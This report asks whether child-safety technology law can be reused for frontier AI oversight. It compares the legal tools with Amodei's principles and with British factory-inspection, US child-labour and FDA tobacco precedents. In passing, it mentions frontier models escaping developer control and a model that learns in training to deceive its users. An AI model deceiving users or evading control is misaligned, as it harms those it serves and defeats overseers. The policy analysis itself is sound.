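# Can child-safety technology law be reused to oversee frontier AI?

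## What child-safety law builds and what frontier AI oversight needs

Child-safety technology law is the set of statutes, codes and regulators that governments protect children with when they use social media, games and, more recently, AI chatbots. Frontier AI oversight deals with the risk that a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models, will help someone make a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or will escape its developer's control. Several American state laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. Several also treat a risk as catastrophic when it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

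Some campaigners and researchers think child-safety law can make it easier to establish frontier AI oversight. Laws that protect children are popular enough to pass. A serious child-safety statute needs a regulator with technical staff, outside auditors who can examine a model, and a settled rule that AI companies are legally responsible for what they sell. Once these exist for one danger, legislators can adapt them to another instead of starting from nothing.

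In February 2026, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee that he would start with child safety. He called it "incredibly politically salient and winnable right now", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Companies would have to show independent, government-appointed experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, including the risk of suicide among children. Legislators could then add standards that ban products that teach terrorists to make bioweapons or are capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark thinks these additions follow naturally once the law treats AI companies like other companies.

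Public support is the firmest part of this argument. *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* (Transformer, November 2025) cites polls in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the tech sector's growth, and 78% of Britons wanted safety checks on AI products before children get them. The step from the first standard to the later ones is much less certain. A government that can test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager may have nobody who can test what information it can give about pathogens, and may have no legal power to inspect a company that has not released anything.

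### Four instruments for protecting children

Child-safety law works mostly through four instruments, and they differ in how far they depend on there being a child at all.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* lists such a duty for AI developers as one option for legislators. The duty would cover the design, deployment and monitoring of systems for minors. It is modeled on the Kids Online Safety Act, which US senators first introduced in 2022 with social media in mind.

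In a risk assessment, a company studies the harms its service or model could cause and sets out how it will reduce them. OpenAI's proposal, *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, would have providers complete one every year for young users and add safeguards in proportion to the risks they identify.

An age-appropriate design code sets standards for how companies must build services that children are likely to use. Britain's data protection regulator has applied such a code since 2021. The code's 15 standards include setting privacy to "high" and turning location tracking off by default.

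Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. California passed a law in 2025 under which device makers and app stores enforce age limits through a simple age signal. In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Bruce Reed (2026) recommends this law as an example for other states. Of the four instruments, age assurance is the most closely tied to children because, unlike a duty of care, an age check leaves no usable rule once the reference to children is removed.

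### What frontier AI overseers say they lack

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an outline for American legislation on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what they would involve. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run, through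 a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei also wants strong security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them.

Amodei's June plan already included much of the testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called for mandatory tests on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The speed limit is newer. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to investor pressure and the need to keep up with competitors. That rather supports Amodei's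 view that voluntary measures cannot be a complete solution.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain why so many of these needs concern the company rather than its product. Some serious risks do not come from a feature of any model. A foreign state might steal a valuable training method, an unvetted new employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems, or a developer might use a powerful model only internally, for instance to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore have the law apply to any firm that spends above a set amount on advanced AI research, for example $1 billion a year. They leave open what the law should require of such a firm, but list possibilities from public disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

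A regulator with the power to stop a release also needs staff who can finish the tests in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would make developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline, so a staff shortage could let a model out before testing was finished.

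David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, opposes rules of this kind. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but startups cannot. On this view, the costs are fixed, so large laboratories can absorb them but businesses that run many small custom models cannot. Sacks had told CBS News in September, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". A high spending threshold would address the concern about startups, but it would miss a small model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

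### Where the instruments fit the needs

| What frontier oversight needs | What child-safety law could supply | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | A power to demand tests before sale; laboratories with practice in testing chatbots | Tests for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, and staff with the clearance to run them |
| Security of model weights | Almost nothing | Protection against spies, thieves and insiders |
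| Incident reports | A regulator able to receive them; a habit of recording harm | Incidents that involve no member of the public |
| Oversight of models inside the company | Very little | Access during training and before release |
| Expert evaluators | Rules on auditors' independence and access | Weapons and security specialists; a permanent place inside the company |
| Power to stop a release | A power to keep an unsafe product off the market, where a statute grants one | Grounds other than harm to minors |
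| Power to stop a training run or slow self-improvement | Nothing | The whole power |

The gaps share a cause, which is that a child-safety duty normally begins when a service reaches a child, or is likely to. Amodei's risk assessment begins when training does, perhaps months earlier, and would apply even if no customer ever used the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related argument against rules that regulate how AI is used. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice and may be the ones it deceives.

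A duty of care is easier to adapt to frontier AI than the other instruments, at least on paper. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed it, but its drafters evidently had no trouble applying a duty of care to catastrophic harm. Enforcing it is harder. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought money from a developer whose carelessness caused such harm, but money is a weak remedy after a mass-casualty event. A regulator who wants to act earlier needs the access and expertise listed in the table's right-hand column.

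### The dispute over starting with children

Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety in media and technology, told Transformer that testing products for harm would protect everyone, not only the children who use them. Weiss compares AI with a child's car seat, which a company cannot sell if the test dummy flies through the windscreen. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* compares AI with drugs, and demands tests before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.

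Common Sense Media lobbied for a California bill, AB 1064, whose original text would have required AI makers' products to undergo a safety audit. That requirement was the part most relevant to frontier oversight, but legislators dropped it and passed a weaker version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the weaker bill in October 2025, saying that it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of the products.

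The car seat is also a doubtful comparison. Ball and Ramakrishnan liken frontier AI to banking rather than to medicines. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. If they are right, regulators who enforce a law that requires one test before sale learn only part of the job, because they do not learn to supervise a firm continuously.

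Sonia Livingstone, a professor of social psychology at the London School of Economics, prefers "safety by design", which means regulating how a company builds a product instead of waiting to penalise each harm. Livingstone argues that such rules can cover risks nobody has yet thought of. Livingstone also says adults are as open as children to manipulation by a flattering chatbot, so action against it would benefit everybody. This is a good reason to expect child-safety rules to spread to adult users, but a weaker reason to expect them to spread to bioweapons, where the user endangers other people. A legal duty on the design process would have wider benefits if legislators wrote it broadly enough to cover what happens before release.

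Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, would reverse Tegmark's order. He told Transformer that federal rules should ideally require transparency and audits of how well frontier companies' safety and security practices work, "with specific risks like [those to children] treated within that larger framework". The fear is that a patchwork of laws, each aimed at one risk, would place conflicting demands on companies and leave gaps. Brundage has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that presses for independent audits, meaning checks by an outside body that end in a written result (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors, sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous verification that would hold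 up even against attempts to deceive the auditor. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, also discuss auditing the organisations that build models rather than only the models, which is close to the Carnegie proposal.

Legislators in California and Illinois have taken up outside auditing, but who should do it remains unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that a government team might be faster because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Child-safety law could help private assessors develop if it created paid work for auditors first. So far, some of the help has gone from frontier AI to child safety. Reed, writing for Common Sense Media in May 2026, counted a dozen government AI safety institutes around the world, most of them focused on national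 security threats. Common Sense Media set up its own Youth AI Safety Institute to fill the gap this left for children, with funders including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Agenda for Ensuring Child Safety in the AI Era* proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead federal work on AI safety for children. The institute already houses CAISI, so one agency could end up doing both kinds of work.

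In *AI & Child Safety*, Anton Leicht agrees with Tegmark that concern for children opens a rare political opportunity, but expects narrow laws to waste it. Leicht argues that age gates fail because children lie about their age, borrow adult accounts or move to worse services. Leicht also cites a steep rise in downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, when Britain's online safety law took effect. Even when a rule fails, the developer can say that the system worked and the child or the parents broke the rules. Leicht concludes that companies have a motive to support narrow fixes, which relieve the pressure for anything broader. Leicht would instead use the opportunity to create a general framework in which government licenses private regulatory bodies. Leicht's evidence mainly concerns whether age gates work. To support the claim that a narrow law reduces support for a broad one,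 Leicht describes incentives but gives no past example, and Tegmark gave none for the opposite forecast.

A last objection is that the tools themselves may be poor. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. Ambrose argues that many of them copy age verification, content restrictions and bans that worked badly for social media, even though chatbots are a very different product. Ambrose prefers parental controls, a device setting that marks a user as a child, research funding and industry standards, and warns against making a scapegoat of sycophancy, the flattery that worries Livingstone. Following this advice might well protect children at lower cost, but it would leave a frontier AI regulator very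 little to reuse.

### Extension, copying and the test for each case

"Spillover" here means using an institution, skill, power or legal rule made for one risk to address another. It takes two forms. Extension applies an existing body or power to the new risk. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, would be extending its role if it used its existing powers over a chatbot that gave instructions for a weapon. Copying borrows the design of an old law or body for a new one, as Georgetown Law's suggested duty for AI developers borrows from a social media bill.

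The difference between extending a child-safety law and copying it matters to Tegmark's argument. Extending the law brings existing staff, budgets and case law, and may need no new statute if the old one is broad enough. Copying it saves drafting time, but somebody still has to win the vote and hire the experts. A bill can also cover both child safety and frontier AI from the start, as one in Utah did, and the child-safety part may then help the rest pass.

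The same six questions apply to a Victorian factory inspector and to a chatbot regulator:

1. What did the child-safety law build: a body, a power, a skill or a legal rule?
2. Did anyone reuse it against another risk, and was that by extension or copying?
3. What triggered the reuse? A disaster, a court case and a planned reform would each offer a different lesson.
4. How long did it take? A change that took fifty years is little help with models that developers replace within months.
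5. What did governments have to add, in expertise, access, money or legal authority?
6. Did the child-safety law make later oversight harder? It might use up political attention, as Leicht fears, or provoke a court ruling that limits other regulators. A narrow federal statute might also override broader state laws on AI, an effect that American lawyers call preemption.

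## The British factory inspectorate: from child labour to nuclear safety

In 1833 a British law on children's working hours created an inspectorate of four men. In 1975 its successor joined the country's nuclear inspectors in a single body, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Of all the precedents for reusing child-protection law against catastrophic risk, this is the one in which the institution moved furthest from its original purpose. But the move took 142 years, and the nuclear inspectors had gained their expertise outside the factory inspectorate.

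Parliament's first attempt at factory law failed because it lacked inspectors. An Act of 1802 limited pauper apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours' work a day, but left enforcement to visitors whom local magistrates appointed, and many of those magistrates owned mills. In 1819 a House of Lords committee found that appointments had declined, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and owners had increasingly stopped registering their mills (Innes, *Origins of the Factory Acts*).

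### Four inspectors for three thousand mills

The *Factories Act 1833* banned children under nine from the textile mills it covered, except silk mills. It limited most of those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and prohibited night work for anyone under eighteen. It also authorised the king to appoint four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom. An inspector could enter a mill at any hour when it was working, question anyone there on oath and demand the registers. He could also make rules for mill owners, try owners who broke them and fine them £1 to £20. Owners could appeal only in forgery cases.

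The Act relied on a crude form of age assurance. A surgeon had to examine each child and certify that it had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old. The former inspector David Eves records in *Two steps forward, one step back* that Leonard Horner, the best known of the four inspectors, found gross negligence among the surgeons. One went on trial for issuing false certificates.

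The inspectors had to cover just over three thousand mills, travelling mostly on horseback or by carriage. Robert Rickards, who covered nearly all of northern England and Scotland, died of overwork within three years. The inspectors' assistants could not help much because they had no right to enter the parts of a mill used for manufacturing until 1844. Even so, after a first round of public meetings to explain the law, the inspectors brought 868 cases against 397 employers in 1838.

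Historians disagree about how much the factory inspectorate achieved. A. E. Peacock wrote about the "successful prosecution" of the early Factory Acts in 1984, and Peter Bartrip replied in *Success or failure* (1985). *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) summarises Bartrip's broader view that inspectors became less willing to prosecute as the nineteenth century went on. They settled for "negotiated compliance", which meant persuading employers to obey. They had few resources and disliked prosecuting middle-class businessmen, many of whom were magistrates, and their superiors at the Home Office preferred to avoid conflict. The sociologist W. Carson adds that keeping inspectors separate from the police made factory crime seem less serious than other crime.

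### From working hours to dangerous machines

The first large extension came eleven years after the original law, when the *Factories Act 1844* made inspectors responsible for machinery safety. It also took away their power to make rules and act as magistrates. Owners had to fence flywheels, water-wheels and hoists wherever children or young persons might pass or work, along with all the shafting that carried power through the mill. The Act also barred women, as well as children and young persons, from cleaning that shafting while it drove the machines. The legal case for fencing still rested partly on children, but the fences protected adult workers equally well.

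The same Act made employers report accidents. An inspector could now serve written notice that a dangerous machine needed fencing and, with a minister's permission, could sue for damages on behalf of an injured worker.

The extension to machinery provoked a backlash from mill owners, who argued that an overhead shaft more than seven feet from the floor was safe without a fence. The inspectors disagreed in a circular of 1854, and could point to 128 serious accidents in three years, 35 of them fatal. The owners formed a national association and sent a deputation to Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, who suspended the circular and then changed his mind. A court ruled for the inspectors. Parliament then passed an Act in 1856 that considerably narrowed the fencing duty, and the inspectors lost most of this safety power. Eves says Parliament did not repair the damage until 1891, 35 years later.

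Parliament extended the law to other industries piecemeal. Acts of 1861 and 1864 added particular trades, and an 1867 Act added any manufacturing premises with fifty or more workers. Parliament gave smaller workshops to local authorities, many of which did not enforce the law. Four years later it transferred the workshops to the factory inspectors, who by then numbered 35, including assistants. The Act of 1878 extended the law to almost all manufacturing. From 1891 a minister could declare a process dangerous and make special rules for it. Rules soon followed for chemical works, explosives works and the bottling of fizzy water, where flying glass injured people.

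The inspectorate appointed its first technical specialists more than half a century after it became responsible for machinery. History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Inspectorates* dates the first medical inspector to 1898. An engineering inspector followed in 1899 and an electrical inspector in 1902.

Parliament was quicker to copy the factory inspectorate than to extend its remit. A royal commission reported in 1842 that mine owners had failings much like those of the textile mill owners, and Parliament banned women and children from working underground the same year. The first mines inspector started in 1843, giving Britain a second inspectorate with its origin in child labour ten years after the first.

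### Disasters, Robens and the Act of 1974

By 1932 there were 246 factory inspectors and over a quarter of a million factories. The law had also grown, usually in response to something that had just gone wrong. Sirrs counts nine Acts and more than 500 sets of regulations before 1974, but some 8 million workers, including those in hospitals and schools, still had no statutory protection. In 1966 a colliery waste tip slid onto the village school at Aberfan in Wales and killed 144 people, most of them children. Mining law did not cover waste tips until Parliament added them in 1969.

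Enforcement did not always increase as the law expanded. In 1956 a fire killed eight people at a Keighley mill, and magistrates fined the company £15. Inspectors had raised the mill's lack of a fire alarm in 1951 but had not pursued it in five later visits.

The major reform of the 1970s began without a disaster. Reported factory accidents had been rising since 1959, and talks between ministers, unions and employers about a new Act had stalled. In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a small committee, largely to break the deadlock. Its chairman, Lord Robens, ran the nationalised coal industry. The committee reported in 1972 that a mass of detailed rules had led employers and workers to treat safety as the government's responsibility. It recommended a single Act built on general duties, one national authority, and far more self-regulation.

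Sirrs traces much of this diagnosis to the Factory Inspectorate itself. John Plumbe, the chief inspector, told the committee that more prosecution would bring diminishing returns, and the committee accepted this without much scrutiny. It largely dismissed the Trades Union Congress's call for more inspectors and higher fines. The Victorian habit of negotiating compliance thus became part of the modern system's design.

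The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in July 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends a similar duty to other people whom the business may put at risk, so the law protected the general public for the first time. A month before the Act passed, an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 men. The previous government had already introduced a bill in January, so the Act did not originate with the explosion. Flixborough did lead to a set of rules on major hazards, which took another decade.

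### Nuclear inspectors join, and leave

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had a separate origin. A reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led to a licensing Act in 1959, and the inspectorate began work at the Ministry of Power in 1960. It passed through three more departments before reaching HSE in 1975, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Inspectorate of Nuclear Installations and successors*. *History of Occupational Safety and Health* describes the move to HSE as reluctant. The move was part of a much larger merger. Sirrs (2016), in *Health and Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001*, counts about 2,800 staff from ten government bodies, who quarrelled over pay and status and did not work as a single organisation until the 1990s.

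The merger changed the nuclear inspectors' legal position more than their work. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told Parliament in 1976 that HSE now appointed them and that the 1974 Act specified their powers (Hansard, 1976). But the detailed safety requirements still came from conditions attached to each site's licence under the older nuclear Acts, as another minister had explained (Hansard, 1975).

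Expertise mostly passed from nuclear safety to factory safety. Sirrs finds that before 1974 only the nuclear inspectorate did much work on the probability of accidents. Other regulators assumed that a well-designed and well-run plant would not fail, but began to doubt this after Flixborough. One of HSE's scientists recalled its survey of the industrial sites at Canvey Island as the first attempt outside the nuclear and space industries to quantify how often equipment such as a storage tank would fail. In 1976 HSE also took joint control of the Atomic Energy Authority's safety and reliability directorate, so that the directorate's risk analysts could work on chemical plants.

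Bryan Harvey, the chief factory inspector, warned in 1971 about the growing stocks of hazardous chemicals on industrial sites, and a year later he called for companies to notify local planners. But the law did not require chemical companies to tell the regulator what they were storing until 1982, eight years after the Flixborough explosion. Regulations in 1984 went further and put into British law a European directive that followed a 1976 dioxin leak at Seveso, in Italy. Under the regime that grew out of these rules, an operator has to make a "safety case", a documented argument that its installation is safe, and the regulator has to assess it before the hazardous work can go ahead. This is the closest precedent in the inspectorate's history for the tests before release that Amodei wants for frontier models. It is expensive for the regulator, which needs staff who can tell a good safety case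 from a bad one.

Offshore oil shows why merging inspectorates can be valuable. Nuclear inspectors left the Department of Energy in 1975, but the department kept responsibility for inspecting rigs and preventing blowouts while also promoting the oil industry. That arrangement ended after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and the inquiry exposed the conflict of interest.

Britain's nuclear inspectors remained part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) until 2014. Their number fell from 115 in December 1976 to 88 three years later, according to Hansard (1980), although the minister attributed the 1978 drop to a transfer of radiation-protection staff. HSE also took on nuclear security in 2007. In 2011 the government set up the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as an agency within HSE, and on 1 April 2014 ONR became an independent statutory corporation. A UK government briefing says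 the change would give ONR flexibility over its finances and employment terms so that it could meet its need for resources. ONR still enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 at 36 licensed sites, according to its *Nuclear site health and safety*.

### How much the old inspectorate contributed

Britain had nuclear inspectors for fifteen years in departments with no connection to factory inspection, so it would have had them without the Factory Acts. The steps from 1833 to 1878 were true extensions, but the nuclear step merged two existing bodies. It is therefore weak evidence that a child-protection regulator can grow into a regulator of catastrophic risk.

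The older body did contribute tested legal powers and experienced people. Eves sees the fencing notice of 1844 as the forerunner of the improvement and prohibition notices that inspectors have been able to issue since 1974. Harvey, for example, became HSE's first deputy director. The merged system also gave nuclear and ordinary workplaces a common legal test, "reasonably practicable". The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* credits that phrase with bringing a uniform approach to radiation and other risks at work.

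The inspectorate's prosecution practice is a poor model for an AI regulator that may have to stop a training run, because it was lenient about asbestos for the sake of good relations. In 1976 the parliamentary ombudsman examined Acre Mill, a Yorkshire asbestos factory that had closed in 1970. Inspectors had known for some time that its dust control was inadequate, and had even trained new recruits there, but they never prosecuted the owner in the thirty years before it closed.

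The general duty of care also has mixed origins. The 1974 Act replaced a line of statutes that began with child labour, but Robens proposed general duties as a remedy for the detailed style of those statutes. The employers' confederation had urged his committee to build the law around the common law's duty of reasonable conduct, which judges had developed in negligence cases. The Factory Acts provided the inspectorate and long experience of the limits of detailed rules, but the idea of a general duty came largely from elsewhere.

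### The duty of care goes online

In 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, began to argue that social media companies should owe their users a statutory duty of care. *A proposal for harm reduction in social media* (Woods, 2018) names three possible models: the 1974 Act, a 1957 Act on the safety of visitors to land and buildings, and a 1990 Act on waste. The full version, *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019), takes the 1974 Act as its starting point. Nobody could write a rule for everything that happens in a workplace, and Woods and Perrin thought the same was true of a social network. They therefore wanted companies to identify the risks themselves and take reasonable steps against them, supervised by a regulator.

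Their draft duty takes the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" from section 2. A second part, modelled on section 3, protects people who do not use the service, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her.

Woods and Perrin's work together began with a 2016 bill prompted by the online abuse of women in public life, rather than with child protection. The duty they proposed covers users of every age, with more safeguards on services that children use. Children's charities then took it up, and the NSPCC based its own model for regulation on their work. The government adopted the approach in a 2019 white paper, and Carnegie UK Trust, which sponsored the proposal, describes it as the core of the bill that became the Online Safety Act. A form of law that came partly from regulating child labour in cotton mills, and was later applied to adult workplaces, had been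 copied to protect children again.

Woods and Perrin noted that the most hazardous industries may need a regulator's consent before they can operate. But they doubted that a power to shut down a provider was suitable for services that carry speech, and proposed large fines instead. That was sensible for social media, but it means that the online duty of care does not include the safety case, which is the part of the 1974 system that frontier AI oversight could use most.

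The 1974 Act may already apply directly to some AI. Section 6 makes anyone who designs or supplies an article for use at work responsible for its safety and for any testing needed to ensure it. In 2018, Lord Stevenson asked the government whether section 6 covered AI and machine-learning software. Baroness Buscombe replied that it did, and that the supplier had to devise the tests. Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to Committee on Standards in Public Life Review of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reprints the exchange and says that few people understood that the existing regime covered AI.

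Section 3 might reach further still. It governs how an employer conducts its business, whether or not it sells anything, so its wording could cover a laboratory whose unreleased model endangered the public, though a court might not read it that way. The government has also restricted the Act's use before. In 1978 Michael Foot, then a minister, wrote to the commission that oversaw HSE and told it to keep out of consumer safety, aviation and fishing because other regulators already covered them.

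## American child labour and tobacco rules that the Supreme Court struck down

Parliament could give Britain's factory inspectors authority over a new danger by passing an Act. American reformers faced tighter limits, because Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, and a federal agency has only those Congress gives it. The federal government cited the protection of children when it began regulating factory labour in 1916 and the sale of tobacco in 1996. The Supreme Court struck down both measures by five votes to four. Congress later achieved much of what each had attempted, but on a different legal basis.

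### A ban on shipping goods that children had made

The 1900 census found about 2 million American children working in mills, mines, fields, factories, shops and streets. Lawyers of the time regarded employment inside a state as the state's business, so Congress could not ban child labour directly, but it could regulate commerce between states. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed using that power against child labour in 1906, and Congress did so in 1916, according to the US National Archives' *Keating-Owen Child Labor Act (1916)*.

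The Keating-Owen Act made it a crime to ship goods to another state or abroad if, in the previous thirty days, they had come from a mine that employed anyone under 16 or a factory that employed anyone under 14. The ban also covered goods from factories where 14- and 15-year-olds worked more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week, or between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m. Federal inspectors could enter mines and factories at any time. A first offence carried a fine of up to $200, and later ones up to $1,000 or three months in prison. The Act did not apply to mills that sold all their goods within their own state.

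Opponents in Congress said the bill regulated production under the pretense of regulating commerce. They relied on an 1895 Supreme Court ruling, as the encyclopedia entry *Keating-Owen Child Labor Act 39 Stat. 675 (1916)* records.

A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop enforcement of the law. In June 1918 the Supreme Court ruled for him in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*. Justice William Day's majority opinion, which FindLaw reprints, held that Congress could ban shipments of lottery tickets and liquor because transporting them helped to cause the harm. Day reasoned that Congress could not do the same for goods made with child labour, because the cloth itself was harmless and the children's work was over by the time it reached the railway.

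The judges did not object to limits on child labour. Day wrote that everyone would admit the need for them, and the lawyers' brief noted that every state already had some. North Carolina's minimum age was twelve. But a law's popularity does not show that Congress has the power to pass it, and Day thought that upholding this one would practically destroy the division of power between Congress and the states.

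The government had argued that states with lax laws gained an unfair advantage over stricter ones. Day replied that state laws setting minimum wages or maximum hours for women might also put those states' businesses at a disadvantage, and that Congress could not even out those differences either. This reasoning made the case, which concerned boys working in a cotton mill, an authority against federal wage and hour laws for adults.

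Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the four dissenters, thought the Act was constitutional because it only controlled what crossed state lines. He considered its effects on a state's own policies irrelevant. He could not see why Congress might use a shipping ban against strong drink "but not as against the product of ruined lives".

Congress tried twice more to restrict child labour. In the Revenue Act of 1919 it taxed businesses that used child labour, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment. Opponents defended states' rights and called the amendment a communist plot, and too few states ratified it.

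### How a case about adult wages ended the ban on federal action

The law that finally succeeded, the Fair Labor Standards Act, was mainly about adults. In *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, a history for the US Labor Department, Grossman describes how President Franklin Roosevelt asked Frances Perkins, the labour secretary, about "that nice unconstitutional bill you had tucked away". Grace Abbott of the federal Children's Bureau suggested that if Perkins had found a way around the Supreme Court, the bill might as well include a clause on child labour (Spartacus Educational's *Fair Labor Standards Act*). Child protection therefore got through Congress as part of a general law, which is the reverse of the order that Tegmark recommends for AI.

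Roosevelt signed the Act in June 1938. It set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and required overtime pay after 44 hours a week, but at first it covered industries with only about a fifth of the labour force. Prosecutors charged Fred Darby, who made lumber in Georgia, with paying less than the minimum and failing to keep proper records. The case had nothing to do with children, but the local federal court applied the reasoning of *Hammer*, decided more than twenty years earlier, and threw out the whole indictment on the ground that manufacture was not interstate commerce.

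The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 1941. Justice Harlan Stone's opinion in *United States v. Darby*, also on FindLaw, overruled *Hammer*. It held that Congress may exclude goods from interstate commerce for any policy reason, subject to the rest of the Constitution, and that courts should not examine the motive. It also held that Congress may regulate activity inside a single state if that activity has "a substantial effect on interstate commerce". Neither rule is specific to labour. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *United States v. Darby, 312 U.S. 100 (1941)*, call the decision "the clear break with the recent constitutional past".

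The Keating-Owen Act applied only when goods were shipped, much as a child-safety duty usually begins only when a service reaches a child. *Darby* let Congress regulate the production itself. Under its test, Congress could probably regulate a training run in one data centre even if the developer never released the model. A court would have to accept, though, that the run substantially affected interstate commerce.

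### Kessler's case for treating cigarettes as devices

By the 1990s few people doubted that Congress could regulate cigarettes. The dispute was over whether Congress had already given that power to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, medical devices and food.

David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, argued for action in a talk at Columbia University's law school. Senator Paul Simon had it printed in the Congressional Record as *Dr. David A. Kessler's Speech on Tobacco* (1995). Kessler called nicotine addiction "a pediatric disease". He said that smoking kills adults but the epidemic "begins in childhood", because a person who has not started by 19 is unlikely ever to start.

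This argument answered the tobacco industry's main defence, that smoking is a free choice by adults. Kessler's best example was the advertising campaign featuring the cartoon character Joe Camel. Camel's share of smokers under 18 rose from 2 or 3% to at least 13%, while its share of the adult market stayed at about 4%. The argument also meant that a rule for children could greatly benefit adults, because smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and people who never started as children would mostly avoid dying from it.

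Kessler still needed legal authority to regulate tobacco. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The FDA thought it had to prove both that nicotine was addictive and that the companies intended this effect. According to CancerNetwork's *Dr. Kessler Corrects Misapprehension FDA Cannot Regulate Tobacco Products*, a year-long investigation that began in February 1994 found that manufacturers controlled the amount of nicotine smokers received and had researched its effects for thirty years.

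The FDA claimed authority over tobacco by arguing that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it. The agency said it could regulate such a combination under either its drug or its device powers, and it chose the device rules because they were more flexible. One of them allowed it to restrict the sale of a device that could not otherwise be reasonably safe. In August 1995 the FDA proposed limits on how companies sold and advertised tobacco to minors. It received over 700,000 comments, more than on any other subject in its history, and issued the final rule a year later.

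### Why the evidence of harm worked against the FDA

Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued. In 1997 a district judge accepted the FDA's authority over tobacco but rejected its advertising limits. An appeals court then rejected the FDA's claim to any authority over tobacco, and the Supreme Court agreed in March 2000.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) used the FDA's own findings to reject its claim of authority over tobacco. The law allows a device on the market only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe, and the FDA had documented at length that tobacco was not. If cigarettes were devices, the agency would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, mostly about warnings and advertising, and all of them assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale.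 The FDA had also denied throughout its history that it had this authority, and Congress had rejected bills to grant it.

The agency had anticipated this difficulty and argued that a ban would itself be dangerous, because it would leave tens of millions of addicts in withdrawal and create a black market. O'Connor replied that the agency was comparing one policy with another, when the statute required it to judge whether the product was safe for the person using it. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that cigarettes plainly fitted the statutory definitions and that the Act's purpose was to protect public health.

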